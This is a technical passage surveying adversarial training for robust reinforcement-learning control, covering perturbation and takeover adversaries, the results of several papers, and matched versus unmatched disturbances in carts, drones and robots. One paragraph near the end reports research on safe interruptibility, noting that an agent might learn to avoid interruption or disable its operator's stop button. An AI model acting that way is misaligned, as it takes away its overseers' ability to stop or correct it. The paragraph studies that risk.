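The additive form has another problem at full power, because a + δ can exceed what the motor can deliver. A bound on δ alone doesn't specify what happens then. If the simulator clips the command, as in the table, a push beyond the limit has no effect, so the adversary loses half its range. The protagonist can exploit this by always driving at full power in one direction or the other. This doesn't work against the blended form, because the adversary's range is 2 newtons wide at every command.

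Some evidence suggests that policies benefit from extreme commands. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained additive adversaries to steer simulated robots to the wrong destination. Across 20 separately trained policies driving a small car, the more often a policy issued commands of exactly −1 or 1, the less its adversary achieved. Clipping is a plausible reason, although a correlation across 20 policies can't establish it. Such policies mostly switch between the two extremes, and Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of control wears out physical parts.

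The same study tried three ways of training a policy to resist. Only one worked, which was to take a policy that could already do the task and continue training it under attack. Training both players together from scratch failed, and so did training a new policy against an already trained adversary. In one set of tests, the successful method reduced the number of times per run that the adversary brought the robot to the wrong destination from 10.8 to 6.0. It also reduced the robot's own successes without an attack from 11.5 to 9.4. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) follows a similar order. It first trains a policy on a fixed set of undisturbed data, then computes harmful perturbations for that policy and continues training with them applied.

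### Building the adversary into the critic

Training a separate adversary takes additional simulator runs. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. Their method, optimal adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI), includes the adversary's choice when calculating the protagonist's value.

A critic normally learns from the Bellman operator, a rule that sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. OA-PI inserts a minimum over the perturbation:

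(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E over s′ of [ min over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E over a′ from π(s′) of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ].

Nie and colleagues prove that each application of this rule multiplies the error by at most γ. Repeated application converges to Q_adv(s, a), the return from executing a in state s if the worst possible adversary interferes at every later step. The value of s′ includes the harm the adversary can do afterwards, so the rule captures an adversary that plans ahead. In any state, this adversary chooses the δ that gives the lowest Q_adv, so no separate network has to learn its move.

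Finding that δ still takes a search, since Q_adv is a neural network. Nie and colleagues use 15 to 20 small gradient steps and keep δ within ±ε throughout. Their main algorithm, OA-TD3, adds this to TD3, a refinement of DDPG:

1. Run the protagonist without an adversary, apart from the usual exploration noise, and store the data.
2. Train the ordinary critic Q and the second critic Q_adv on these data.
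3. Update the protagonist to increase ωQ(s, a) + (1 − ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ), where δ is the worst perturbation found and ω is a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. If the gradients of the two terms point in conflicting directions, remove from each the part that opposes the other.

The objective in step 3 gives about half its weight to nominal performance, so the algorithm optimizes for a compromise rather than the max-min solution. Step 1 reduces the simulation needed, but it makes the second critic learn mostly from states that an undisturbed protagonist visits. The critic's estimates may be poor in the states a real adversary would drive the robot into.

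The theory and the algorithms also treat the coin in the one-step game differently. The Bellman operator takes the minimum over δ outside the average over a′, so the adversary chooses δ without seeing which action the protagonist has drawn. OA-PPO, the version for randomised policies, updates the policy using the worst δ for the particular action drawn. With ε = 0.2 and commands clipped at ±1, the coin earns 0.82 against an adversary that can't see the drawn action and 0.64 against one that can. OA-PPO therefore trains the protagonist against a stronger adversary than the theory describes, and doesn't reward it for being unpredictable.

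The proof that OA-PI ends at the optimal policy wrongly exchanges a max and a min in one step. The order matters in the one-step game with ε = 0.2, where the protagonist's best fixed action guarantees 0.64, but the protagonist can get at least 1 if the adversary commits first. The proof doesn't need the exchange, however, because a policy that no further round can improve already satisfies the max-min equation.

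### What the tests of OA-PI found

Nie and colleagues tested their policies under several attacks. In the strongest, they trained a new Q_adv for each frozen policy and used 30 gradient steps to find the worst δ for every action. Commands ran from −1 to 1, and ε was 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 0.2 for the other three tasks. The table below gives the average return, where higher is better. The column for Tessler and colleagues' methods shows the better score from the NR-MDP and PR-MDP versions.

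| Task | Condition | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | NR-MDP or PR-MDP | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No attack | 5548 | 5330 | 705 | 6228 |
| Ant | Strongest attack | 719 | 2130 | 56 | 2853 |
| Walker2d | No attack | 3953 | 3830 | 2616 | 4725 |
| Walker2d | Strongest attack | 740 | 1064 | 1070 | 1172 |
| Hopper | No attack | 3155 | 2887 | 2865 | 3618 |
| Hopper | Strongest attack | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
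| HalfCheetah | No attack | 9745 | 11167 | 1461 | 12088 |
| HalfCheetah | Strongest attack | 2941 | 2902 | 676 | 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every row, and it improved on ordinary TD3 even without an attack. But under the strongest attack it still lost about three quarters of its return on every task except Ant. Under that attack, its lead over the next-best method was also small compared with the standard errors, which on Walker2d were 317 for OA-TD3 and 229 for Tessler and colleagues' methods. The advantage was clearer against a weaker attack that minimises the ordinary critic Q, where OA-TD3 scored 2554 on Hopper and TD3 scored 1110. This gain depended on step 4, which resolves the conflicts between gradients. Without it, OA-TD3 scored 1025.

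These results are weak evidence about whether the blended or the additive form is better. Agents trained with Tessler and colleagues' methods had barely learned Ant and HalfCheetah, even without an attack. Nie and colleagues also trained them with the settings recommended in 2019, which include α = 0.1. With that setting, an NR-MDP adversary can shift an action in the middle of the motor's range only half as far as the test attacks, which used ε = 0.2. All of the attacks perturb actions, which OA-TD3 was trained to withstand, so the results don't show how it copes with a heavier body or a slippery floor.

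The randomised version gave similar results. On Walker2d, OA-PPO scored 4705 without an attack and 1936 under the strongest one, compared with 4324 and 1319 for ordinary PPO. PPO trained with random action noise scored 4366 and 899, so training with noise gave no protection against a deliberate attack on this task.

Nie and colleagues also tested the Walker2d policy trained with ε = 0.2 at other strengths. Under the strongest attack, OA-TD3 scored 4099 at ε = 0.1, 1172 at 0.2 and 351 at 0.4, while TD3 scored 2492, 740 and 95. The OA-TD3 policy held up well against an adversary half as strong as the one it trained with, but not against one equally strong. Random perturbations did much less harm, leaving OA-TD3 with a score of 4463 even at ε = 0.4.

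In one example, the protagonist pushes a ball through a small maze from one corner to a goal. TD3 found a path close to the walls, where a slight change to the command could cause a collision, while OA-TD3 found one that kept a safe distance.

The method needs no extra steps in the simulator, but the search for δ is slow. For the same number of steps on Walker2d, training took 5.4 hours with OA-TD3 and 1.9 hours with TD3. Nie and colleagues also list keeping ε constant throughout a run as a limitation, because real disturbances vary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the perturbation's strength during training.

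## How does an adversary that takes over the controls work?

The designer of a takeover adversary chooses whether it gets the controls at random steps, as in the PR-MDP, or on a fixed schedule, as in RARARL. This choice determines how many steps in a row the adversary can stay in control.

### Takeover at random steps

In the PR-MDP, where α is the probability of a takeover, the executed command u follows the mixture

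u ~ (1 − α) π(· | s) + α μ(· | s).

The draws at different steps are independent, and the reward and next state depend only on u. The rule never averages two commands, so it also works for a motor that can only turn left or right, which the NR-MDP can't handle.

Let v(s) be the expected return from state s onwards when both players play optimally. In the PR-MDP, as Tessler and colleagues show, the calculation splits into two separate parts:

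v(s) = (1 − α) max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E v(s′) ] + α min over w of [ r(s, w) + γ E v(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed command. The first part contains only a and the second only w. The protagonist can therefore find its best command without guessing the adversary's, and if several commands are equally good, it can simply pick one of them. The same holds for the adversary. This is why the PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and why swapping the max and the min changes nothing.

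The one-step game with reward u² shows how the PR-MDP differs from the blended NR-MDP. With α = 0.1, the NR-MDP protagonist could guarantee 0.64 with a fixed command and 0.81 by tossing a coin. In the PR-MDP, a protagonist that always plays +1 gets a reward of 1 when its command goes through, which happens with probability 0.9. The adversary's best command is 0, which gives no reward, so the average is 0.9. Tossing a coin between +1 and −1 also gives 0.9.

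In this game the protagonist would play +1 or −1 even if there were no adversary. Under the PR-MDP, the adversary doesn't change the protagonist's best action in any one-step task, because the choice of a that is best doesn't depend on α. In longer tasks, the adversary influences the protagonist through v(s′). A possible takeover lowers the value of states in which one bad command does lasting harm, so the protagonist learns to avoid them. When balancing the pole, for example, it has a reason to keep the cart away from the ends of the track.

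### Solving the game by policy iteration

Policy iteration for the PR-MDP has the same two stages as for the NR-MDP, but stage 2 is simpler. Stage 1 finds the protagonist's best reply to the current adversary. In stage 2, for each state s, the new adversary takes the command w that minimises r(s, w) + γ E v(s′).

Suppose a robot has to walk past a cliff, and the first adversary happens to be harmless. The protagonist takes the shortest route, along the edge. In the second stage, the adversary switches to walking the robot off the cliff. The protagonist responds by taking a route further from the edge, and the adversary learns to step towards the cliff from there too.

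The values computed along the way approach the right answer from above. In each round, v is the protagonist's best return against one particular adversary, which can't be lower than its best return against the worst one. Each update of the adversary can only bring v down or leave it unchanged. Tessler and colleagues prove that the largest error over all states shrinks in every round:

‖vₖ₊₁ − v*‖ ≤ (1 − η + γη) ‖vₖ − v*‖,

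where v* is the true value of the game and η is a step size between 0 and 1. The new adversary follows the commands from stage 2 with probability η and its old policy otherwise. With η = 1, the factor is just γ, the same rate as for the NR-MDP. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999, and halving the error can take 693 rounds instead of 69.

Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to be less sensitive to errors, but leave the analysis to future work. It also extends more naturally to neural networks. They prove that the minimisation in stage 2 selects the policy that a standard gradient method would move towards, so a gradient step on the adversary's weights is a reasonable substitute for an exact update. The resulting algorithm resembles the one for the NR-MDP, except that each player evaluates the critic's gradient at its own command rather than at the blend.

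In one experiment with neural networks, Tessler and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist, and performance fell. This departs from the theory, in which it makes no difference which player fully optimises against the other. The researchers suggest that the protagonist may have had too few updates, or that a stronger adversary made training settle sooner on a poor solution.

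### Why the learning rule has to include takeovers

If the model is unknown, the protagonist has to learn from experience. A simple method is Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the executed action towards a target:

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Letting an adversary replace some of the actions during training doesn't necessarily make Q-learning cautious, because its target uses the maximum value over next actions, as if the protagonist will always choose the next one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that a solution to Q-learning's equations is therefore optimal for the task without takeovers, even if the data come from a task with many of them, so a protagonist trained this way would still walk along the edge of the cliff.

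Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, computes its target using the next action executed. Since the adversary sometimes chooses this action, Sarsa's values reflect the risk of takeover. Langlois and Everitt show that if Sarsa instead draws the next action from the protagonist's own policy, it does not account for takeovers, just like Q-learning.

The result for Q-learning also depends on which action the program updates the table for. It holds when the program uses the action that was executed. If the program uses the action the protagonist intended, a takeover looks like an unreliable motor, and ordinary Q-learning will take that into account.

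A more direct solution is to write the takeover into the target. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, do this with what they call the κ-operator. The new target is

r + γ [ (1 − α) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + α min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here α is the same takeover probability as in the PR-MDP, though Klima and colleagues use the letter kappa for it. Suppose that in a state at the edge of a cliff the best action has a value of −5 and the worst, stepping off, has a value of −100. In a safer state further away, the best action is worth −7 and the worst −9. Ordinary Q-learning compares −5 with −7 and prefers the edge. With α = 0.1, the κ-operator gives

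edge: 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−100) = −14.5

further away: 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−9) = −7.2,

so the protagonist keeps its distance. With these numbers, the preference changes once α exceeds about 2 per cent.

The target follows the same equation as the value of the PR-MDP, so both methods have the same solution. Klima and colleagues prove convergence for any fixed α. Taking a maximum, a minimum, or a weighted average of the two never increases the largest difference between two tables, so the factor γ shrinks the error with each update. If α falls to zero during training, the values converge to those of ordinary Q-learning.

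Both players can use the same table, because the adversary picks the action with the lowest entry. Training doesn't require any actual takeovers, which is useful when they represent rare and damaging failures, but the designer has to supply α. Klima and colleagues also allow any number of alternative controllers, each with its own probability, which can depend on the state. One of these could choose actions at random to represent an ordinary fault.

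Learning about takeovers without experiencing any may be harder with neural networks than with a table, where continued exploration eventually reaches every entry. Tessler and colleagues left the adversary's actions out of the training data but kept the rest of their PR-MDP algorithm the same. Most of the improvement over ordinary training disappeared, although the same change made little difference for the NR-MDP. A possible reason is that undisturbed data contain few of the states that follow a full takeover, so the critic has little data for estimating their values.

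### Tests beside cliffs and puddles

Klima and colleagues tested the κ-operator on cliff walking, a small standard task. The usual grid has four rows and twelve columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner and a cliff along the ten squares between them. Each move earns a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start.

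Suppose the adversary steps towards the cliff whenever it takes over, and the protagonist then returns to its chosen row. The chance of a fall for α = 0.1 is given below, excluding the start square, which is beside the cliff on every route.

| Route | Moves if undisturbed | Takeovers in a row needed for a fall | Crossings that end in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 1 | 65% |
| One row higher | 15 | 2 | 10% |
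| Top row | 17 | 3 | 1% |

Each extra row adds two moves and makes a fall roughly six to nine times less likely. At α = 0.1, the top row is clearly the best. At α = 0.001, a walker on the edge falls in about 1 per cent of crossings. These falls lower the average score by about 1 point, which is less than the penalty for two extra moves, so even a robust policy should stay on the edge.

Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes without takeovers, then tested it with takeover probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, setting α in the κ-operator to the true probability each time. On cliff walking, their methods compared well with the alternatives, but over part of the range they did only about as well as Sarsa or Expected Sarsa, a less noisy variant. The task offers few routes to choose from, and all methods took a random action 10 per cent of the time while learning. Sarsa and Expected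 Sarsa account for these random steps in their value estimates, so they learn to avoid the edge without any model of an adversary.

The second task, Puddle World, has more routes. Two agents steer one robot across a grid with puddles, one choosing vertical moves and the other horizontal. Each move again carries a penalty of 1, and stepping into a puddle carries a penalty of 100 and returns the robot to the start. At most one agent loses control at a time, each with probability α/2. The κ version of Q-learning beat the ordinary methods over the whole range of α. Even at α = 0.001, it chose a path that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles.

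Klima and colleagues also trained the methods on data that included takeovers. With a 10 per cent takeover probability, the κ methods had their clearest advantage in the first 100 episodes, when the other methods had seen few takeovers. After 100,000 episodes, the κ methods still beat Q-learning and Sarsa and did at least as well as Expected Sarsa.

A designer will rarely know the true takeover probability, so the last test held α at 0.1 and varied the true probability around it. The κ methods still beat the others at every probability tested in Puddle World. On cliff walking they performed about as well as Sarsa, whose results varied widely between runs. This suggests that a rough estimate of α is good enough, at least for errors of this size on small grids. The convergence proof requires γ to be less than 1, so it doesn't directly cover these experiments, none of which used discounting.

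### How much experience does robustness cost?

Klima and colleagues prove that their methods converge, but not how quickly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, provide an algorithm with a guaranteed speed, called Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC). They consider tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the protagonist knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics at the start. In each episode, ARRLC does the following:

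1. Run the two policies in a simulator, executing the adversary's action with probability α. Record the reward and the next state for each action tried.
2. From all the data so far, compute a high estimate and a low estimate of each action's value. The gap between them is wide for actions with little data.
3. Give the protagonist the action with the best high estimate in each state, and the adversary the action with the worst low estimate.
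4. Combine the estimates for the two chosen actions, with weights 1 − α and α, to get a high and a low value for each state.

The high estimates lead the protagonist to try actions that might be good, and the low ones lead the adversary to try actions that might be harmful. With high probability, the best possible worst-case return lies below the high estimate for the starting state, and the current policy's worst-case return lies above the low estimate. The difference between the two estimates limits how far the policy can be from optimal. Liu and colleagues call this difference a certificate, and the algorithm returns the policy with the smallest one.

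The guarantee takes two forms. To find a policy whose worst-case return is within a small ε of the best possible, ARRLC needs a number of episodes of order

S A H³ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Its regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over K episodes, is of order √(S A H³ K) when K is large. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

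Both results match, up to logarithmic factors, the known lower limits for ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary learning is the special case α = 0, so no algorithm that works for every α can do substantially better. Preparing for random takeovers therefore needs no more data, in order of magnitude, than learning the task without an adversary.

ARRLC needs fewer episodes than is usual for a two-player game. Liu and colleagues compare it with two general algorithms for such games, one of which needs A times as many episodes and the other H² times as many, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. In a general game, a learner has to find out what happens for every pair of actions, but in the PR-MDP the simulator executes only one of the two. Whatever the protagonist learns about an action therefore also applies when the adversary chooses it.

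Liu and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm that stores no model of the dynamics. It too needs H² times as many episodes as ARRLC, a factor of 10,000 for episodes of 100 steps. These are worst-case guarantees for tasks with finitely many states, and we can infer little from them about a neural network controlling a robot.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on cliff walking and an inverted pendulum with α = 0.2. They then tested the policies with random actions or with a fixed adversary, which always stepped down towards the cliff or always pushed the cart left with 0.5 newtons. ARRLC earned much higher rewards overall than a similar algorithm that ignores takeovers, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. These tests are better evidence of learning speed than of robustness to the worst case, because an adversary that always makes the same move is easy to prepare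 for.

### Taking turns at the wheel

RARARL replaces the random draw with a schedule. The protagonist drives for m steps, then the adversary drives for n steps, and the cycle repeats. Both choose from the same set of actions. In Pan and colleagues' tests on a simulated racing car, these were nine combinations of steering and acceleration.

Each player learns only from its own steps and treats the other's as part of the environment. This requires a change to the Q-learning target, because the state that follows the protagonist's last action belongs to the adversary. The protagonist's target adds up the rewards during the adversary's turn and then continues from the first state in which the protagonist drives again:

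r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ r_{t+n} + γⁿ⁺¹ max over a of Q(s_{t+n+1}, a).

If n is 1, the protagonist's target is r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² max Q(s_{t+2}, a), so a crash during the adversary's turn counts against the action that preceded it. This formula applies only to the last step of the protagonist's turn. On earlier steps, the protagonist also chooses the next action, so the ordinary target applies. The adversary's target has the same form, with the signs of the rewards reversed and a sum over the protagonist's m steps.

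A schedule also means that only one player chooses an action in each state, provided the state includes a count of the steps left in the turn. That player can take its best action, so an optimal deterministic policy exists, as in the PR-MDP. However, the protagonist could use the count to take its risks early in its turn, when no takeover is close. Pan and colleagues' network receives only the last four camera images, which makes this harder.

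Pan and colleagues let the protagonist drive alone for the first 550,000 steps, because it couldn't earn any reward when they introduced the adversary too early. Over the first 500,000 steps, they gradually reduced the protagonist's share of random exploratory actions from 100 to 2 per cent. The remaining 50,000 steps gave its driving time to stabilise. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), a study of power grids, limits its adversary for a similar reason. This adversary attacks the grid itself and can do so only once every k steps, partly because more frequent attacks would cause constant blackouts during training.

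### Random or scheduled takeover?

Pan and colleagues argue for separate turns because a single risky action may not put a car in danger, so the adversary needs more power to cause an accident. This is a sensible reason to let it drive several steps in a row, which independent draws rarely allow. At α = 0.1, the probability that the adversary controls three given steps in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001. A schedule of m = 27 and n = 3 gives it the same share of the steps but produces a three-step takeover in every 30-step cycle.

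The experiments used m = 10 and n = 1, so the adversary controlled about 9 per cent of the steps, close to the PR-MDP with α = 0.1. It never controlled two steps in a row. In this respect it was weaker than an adversary that takes over at random with α = 0.1, which would control two given consecutive steps with probability 0.01. The experiments therefore can't show whether longer takeovers produce safer drivers.

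The cliff example shows why this could matter. If takeovers last one step and the protagonist then has ten steps to recover, a walker one row above the edge never falls while crossing, so a protagonist trained on this schedule has no reason to go higher. Under random takeovers with α = 0.1, the same route ends in a fall about one time in ten. Random takeovers are occasionally long, so any extra distance from the edge has some value. A schedule with n = 3 would also teach the walker to use the top row, though it could still fall from there.

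An adversary that controls only one step at a time can still plan across its turns. Pan and colleagues show a run in which a trained adversary makes a car hit the wall on the right, against a basic driver that had never trained with takeovers. They explain that random actions can't do this because a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction. With n = 1, the protagonist takes ten steps between one adversary step and the next, so a crash also requires the protagonist to fail to correct the drift.

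### What the driving experiments found

RARARL adds a second feature, a penalty for risk. The protagonist's network has ten outputs that estimate the value of the same action, each trained on a different random selection of the data. When choosing an action, the protagonist subtracts a multiple of their variance from the estimated value:

Q(s, a) − λ Var[Q(s, a)], with λ = 0.1.

The adversary adds the same kind of term to its own values, so it favours actions whose consequences are uncertain. The variance measures how much the ten estimates differ, which isn't quite the same as how much the outcomes vary. With enough data, all ten could converge on the average value of an action that still sometimes causes a crash.

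Pan and colleagues trained six drivers in the racing simulator TORCS, on an oval track. A driver earned small rewards for progress and lost 2.5 on any step when the car was stuck or damaged. They tested each driver without interference, with a random action after every ten of its own, and with a trained adversary acting equally often. The table gives the average loss from accidents per episode, where values closer to zero are better. DQN is a version of Q-learning with a neural network, and "ensemble" means the network has ten outputs.

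| Training | Undisturbed | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no takeover | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, no takeover | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, learned adversary, risk terms (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

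The effect of the learned adversary is clearest in the two rows without risk terms. Against a trained adversary, the driver trained with one lost 1.0 per episode, compared with 2.1 for the driver trained with random actions. Both had experienced takeovers equally often, so the improvement came from how the adversary chose its actions. Training with the learned adversary also reduced the loss under random actions from 1.0 to 0.5, but increased the loss in undisturbed driving from 0.10 to 0.30.

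Adding the risk terms reduced the loss against a trained adversary from 1.0 to 0.1, or about one bad step in 25 episodes. It also removed the disadvantage in undisturbed driving. For the driver trained with random actions, the risk term reduced the loss against the adversary only from 2.1 to 2.0. The penalty therefore seems to work well only when dangerous situations occur in the training data.

The experiment doesn't show which player's risk term was responsible, because RARARL made the protagonist more cautious and the adversary more likely to seek uncertain situations at the same time. Training a cautious protagonist against an ordinary learned adversary would have separated the two effects. The figures also come from one track, and Pan and colleagues report them as "average best" results without a measure of how much they varied.

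Pan and colleagues present the learned adversary without risk terms as a comparison with RARL, but that adversary takes over the steering and accelerator, while RARL's adversary applies forces to the simulated body. The comparison therefore shows what the risk terms add to an adversary that takes over the controls, but not whether taking over the controls works better than applying forces.

### Learning to expect a loss of control

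All these methods teach the protagonist to expect takeovers and plan around them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want to prevent this when a human operator takes over with a stop button. They describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it in. A robot that learns from these interruptions may decide to stay indoors, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes, and a more capable one might learn to disable the button. Mathematically, these interruptions have the same form as takeovers in the PR-MDP, with a fixed policy in place of the adversary and a probability that can depend on the state. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy with the highest return under interruptions isn't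 safely interruptible in general, and the PR-MDP looks for a policy of this kind. Q-learning meets their definition under suitable conditions on exploration, because its target doesn't depend on interruptions. With the κ-operator, it would lose that property. But Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. A designer who wants a robot to accept its operator's interventions and still look after its hardware therefore can't treat interventions and motor damage as the same kind of takeover.

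## Which real disturbances can each kind of adversary imitate?

If an adversary can reproduce a particular fault exactly at every step, the protagonist's return on a machine with that fault is at least as high as its return against the worst adversary of that kind. There is no such guarantee for a fault the adversary can't reproduce, although the training may still help. What an adversary can reproduce depends on where it interferes and how strongly.

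### A cart that is heavier than expected

Suppose a simulator models a cart without a pole on a frictionless track. The simulated cart has a mass of 1, so a motor force u produces an acceleration of u. The real cart has a mass of 1.25, so it accelerates at u/1.25 = 0.8u, as if a fifth of the motor's force were missing.

A force adversary that can push on the simulated cart reproduces this with w = −0.2u. If the motor can deliver 10 newtons, the adversary needs a force limit of at least 2 newtons. In an NR-MDP with α = 0.1, the adversary gets the same result by commanding the opposite of what the protagonist commands. Writing b for its command, to keep it apart from the force w, b = −a gives

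0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a.

Both adversaries act at the same moment as the protagonist, so they have to predict its command. They can do so if the protagonist is deterministic, because its command then depends only on the state, which they also see. If the protagonist randomises its commands, they can match the missing force only on average. The reward may also differ slightly from the real one. For example, a heavy cart's motor uses the energy for the full command, but an energy penalty in the NR-MDP counts only 0.8a.

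When the protagonist uses full power, the NR-MDP adversary can oppose it with at most b = −a, so the heaviest cart it can imitate at every command has a mass of 1/(1 − 2α). Imitating a cart of twice the expected mass takes α = 0.25. Lighter carts are harder to imitate, because the blended action can't exceed the motor's maximum. A cart with a mass of 0.8 accelerates at 1.25u, and with α = 0.1 the adversary can imitate it only while the protagonist uses less than about 29 per cent of full power. The motor's maximum doesn't limit a force adversary, which can push in the same direction as the motor.

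The choice b = −a also requires a motor that runs both ways. A drone's propeller usually runs from zero to full thrust, so the adversary's lowest command is 0. With α = 0.1, the blend then delivers 0.9a, and the adversary can imitate a loss of at most 10 per cent.

A takeover adversary with α = 0.1 can command −a whenever it gets control, so the average action is also 0.8a. If the protagonist commands full power for 100 steps, the cart gains about 80 per cent of the speed it would gain without the adversary, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Over 10 steps, the standard deviation is 19 points. The takeover adversary can therefore imitate the heavy cart over long stretches, but not step by step.

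Losing a fifth of the motor's strength would have exactly the same effect on the original cart's motion as the heavier mass does. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats both as an error in the input gain, an unknown factor that multiplies the command. A gain of 0.6 means the motor has lost 40 per cent of its effect.

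### Matched and unmatched disturbances

The pole adds a motion that the motor doesn't drive directly. Writing x for the whole state and ẋ for its rate of change, the dynamics are

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)a + D(x)w.

Here f describes how the system moves by itself, G gives the directions in which the motors can change that motion, and D gives the directions in which a disturbance can change it. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (Cohen, Ong and Ames, 2026) uses this form with different letters and calls a disturbance matched if D(x)w lies in the span of G(x), meaning that some change in the motor commands would have the same effect. Any other disturbance is unmatched. A controller that knew a matched disturbance could cancel it if the motors were strong enough.

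Adversaries that perturb actions or take over control act only through G, so they can imitate only matched disturbances, which enter the system through the same channels as the agent's actions. A force adversary acts through D, which the designer sets by choosing where the forces are applied.

A push on the pole's centre usually turns the pole around its hinge, which the cart's motor can't do directly. The push is therefore matched only if it points exactly along the pole, so that it has no turning effect. *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* (2022) likewise treats a disturbance on the cart as matched and one on the pole's angle as unmatched.

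Conversely, a force adversary may be unable to imitate a motor fault. RARL's adversary pushes only on the pole. When the pole is upright, any push that moves the cart also turns the pole, so the adversary can't imitate a weak cart motor. When the pole is tilted by 5 degrees, the adversary can do so by pushing along the pole, but it needs 11.5 newtons to match 1 newton at the motor. It would have to push on the cart itself to imitate a weak motor reliably.

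Whether an error in mass is matched depends on where the mass is. For a uniform pole on a frictionless hinge, the pole's angular acceleration is

θ̈ = (3/4l)(g sin θ − c cos θ),

where c is the cart's acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Neither the mass of the cart nor that of the pole appears. A wrong mass changes how fast the cart accelerates, but the pole then responds to that acceleration just as it would in the simulator. An action-perturbing adversary that gives the cart the right acceleration therefore reproduces the motion of both. A wrong length changes l, and no motor command can then reproduce both motions at once. Fixing a weight to the tip of the pole makes it swing like a longer pole, so this error is also unmatched.

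The relation above follows from Cheng and colleagues' equations, so the errors in pole mass in their tests were matched. They nevertheless count these errors as unmatched and use this to explain two failures, in one of which the pole's length was also wrong. Friction in the hinge would make a mass error partly unmatched, because a given friction slows a light pole more than a heavy one. Lee and Lee include such damping in their simulated pendulums, so their tests with changed masses include an unmatched part.

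### Drones, arms and walking robots

A drone's propellers push only along the axis of its body. In the two-dimensional model that Cohen and colleagues use, a drone of mass m with thrust T and tilt φ accelerates at −(T/m) sin φ sideways and (T/m) cos φ − g upwards. When the drone is level, sin φ is zero, so a sideways gust is unmatched because thrust can't resist it until the drone tilts. A payload at the drone's centre changes only m, and is matched for the same reason as the heavier cart.

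Cheng and colleagues tested a controller that depends on this distinction. It compares the machine's motion with a model of the undisturbed machine, splits the difference into matched and unmatched parts, and uses the motors to cancel the matched part. They added it to an existing policy for a simulated 4.34-kilogram drone. The drone stayed close to its ideal path when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, and when its mass and inertia were two to five times the expected values. In a sideways wind, the controller helped but couldn't bring the drone close to the ideal path. The experiment had no adversary, but the controller, like an action-perturbing adversary, can act only through the motor commands, so the results indicate which disturbances such an adversary could imitate if it were strong enough.

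Unmatched disturbances are common in robots that can move in more ways than they have motors to control. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) gives drones and cars as examples. *An Approach to Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Uncontrollable Systems* (2022) adds that it may be impossible for any controller to remove such a disturbance's effect on the state. A protagonist trained against unmatched forces may therefore have to learn to limit their effect.

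The difference largely disappears for a robot arm with a motor at every joint. *Online Policy Optimization in Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) points out that every external disturbance on such an arm is equivalent to additional torque at the joints. An adversary that alters torque commands can therefore imitate both a knock on the hand and a worn motor, within the limits of its strength.

An outside force can also be matched on a machine with fewer motors than joints. Cheng and colleagues used a real two-link pendulum with a motor that turned only the first link, and attached a rubber band to the joint between the links. The position of that joint depends only on the angle of the first link, so the band's pull had the same effect as a torque from the motor. Two of their three policies failed with the band attached, but all three succeeded once the controller was added.

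For walking robots, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, argue that changing a simulator's physical parameters is equivalent to adding a joint torque that depends on the robot's state. They take the equations of motion, collect all the terms due to errors in inertia, gravity, contact and the motors, and move them to the side with the motor torques:

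(simulated inertia, gravity and contact terms) = τ + τ_error(x),

where τ is the commanded torque.

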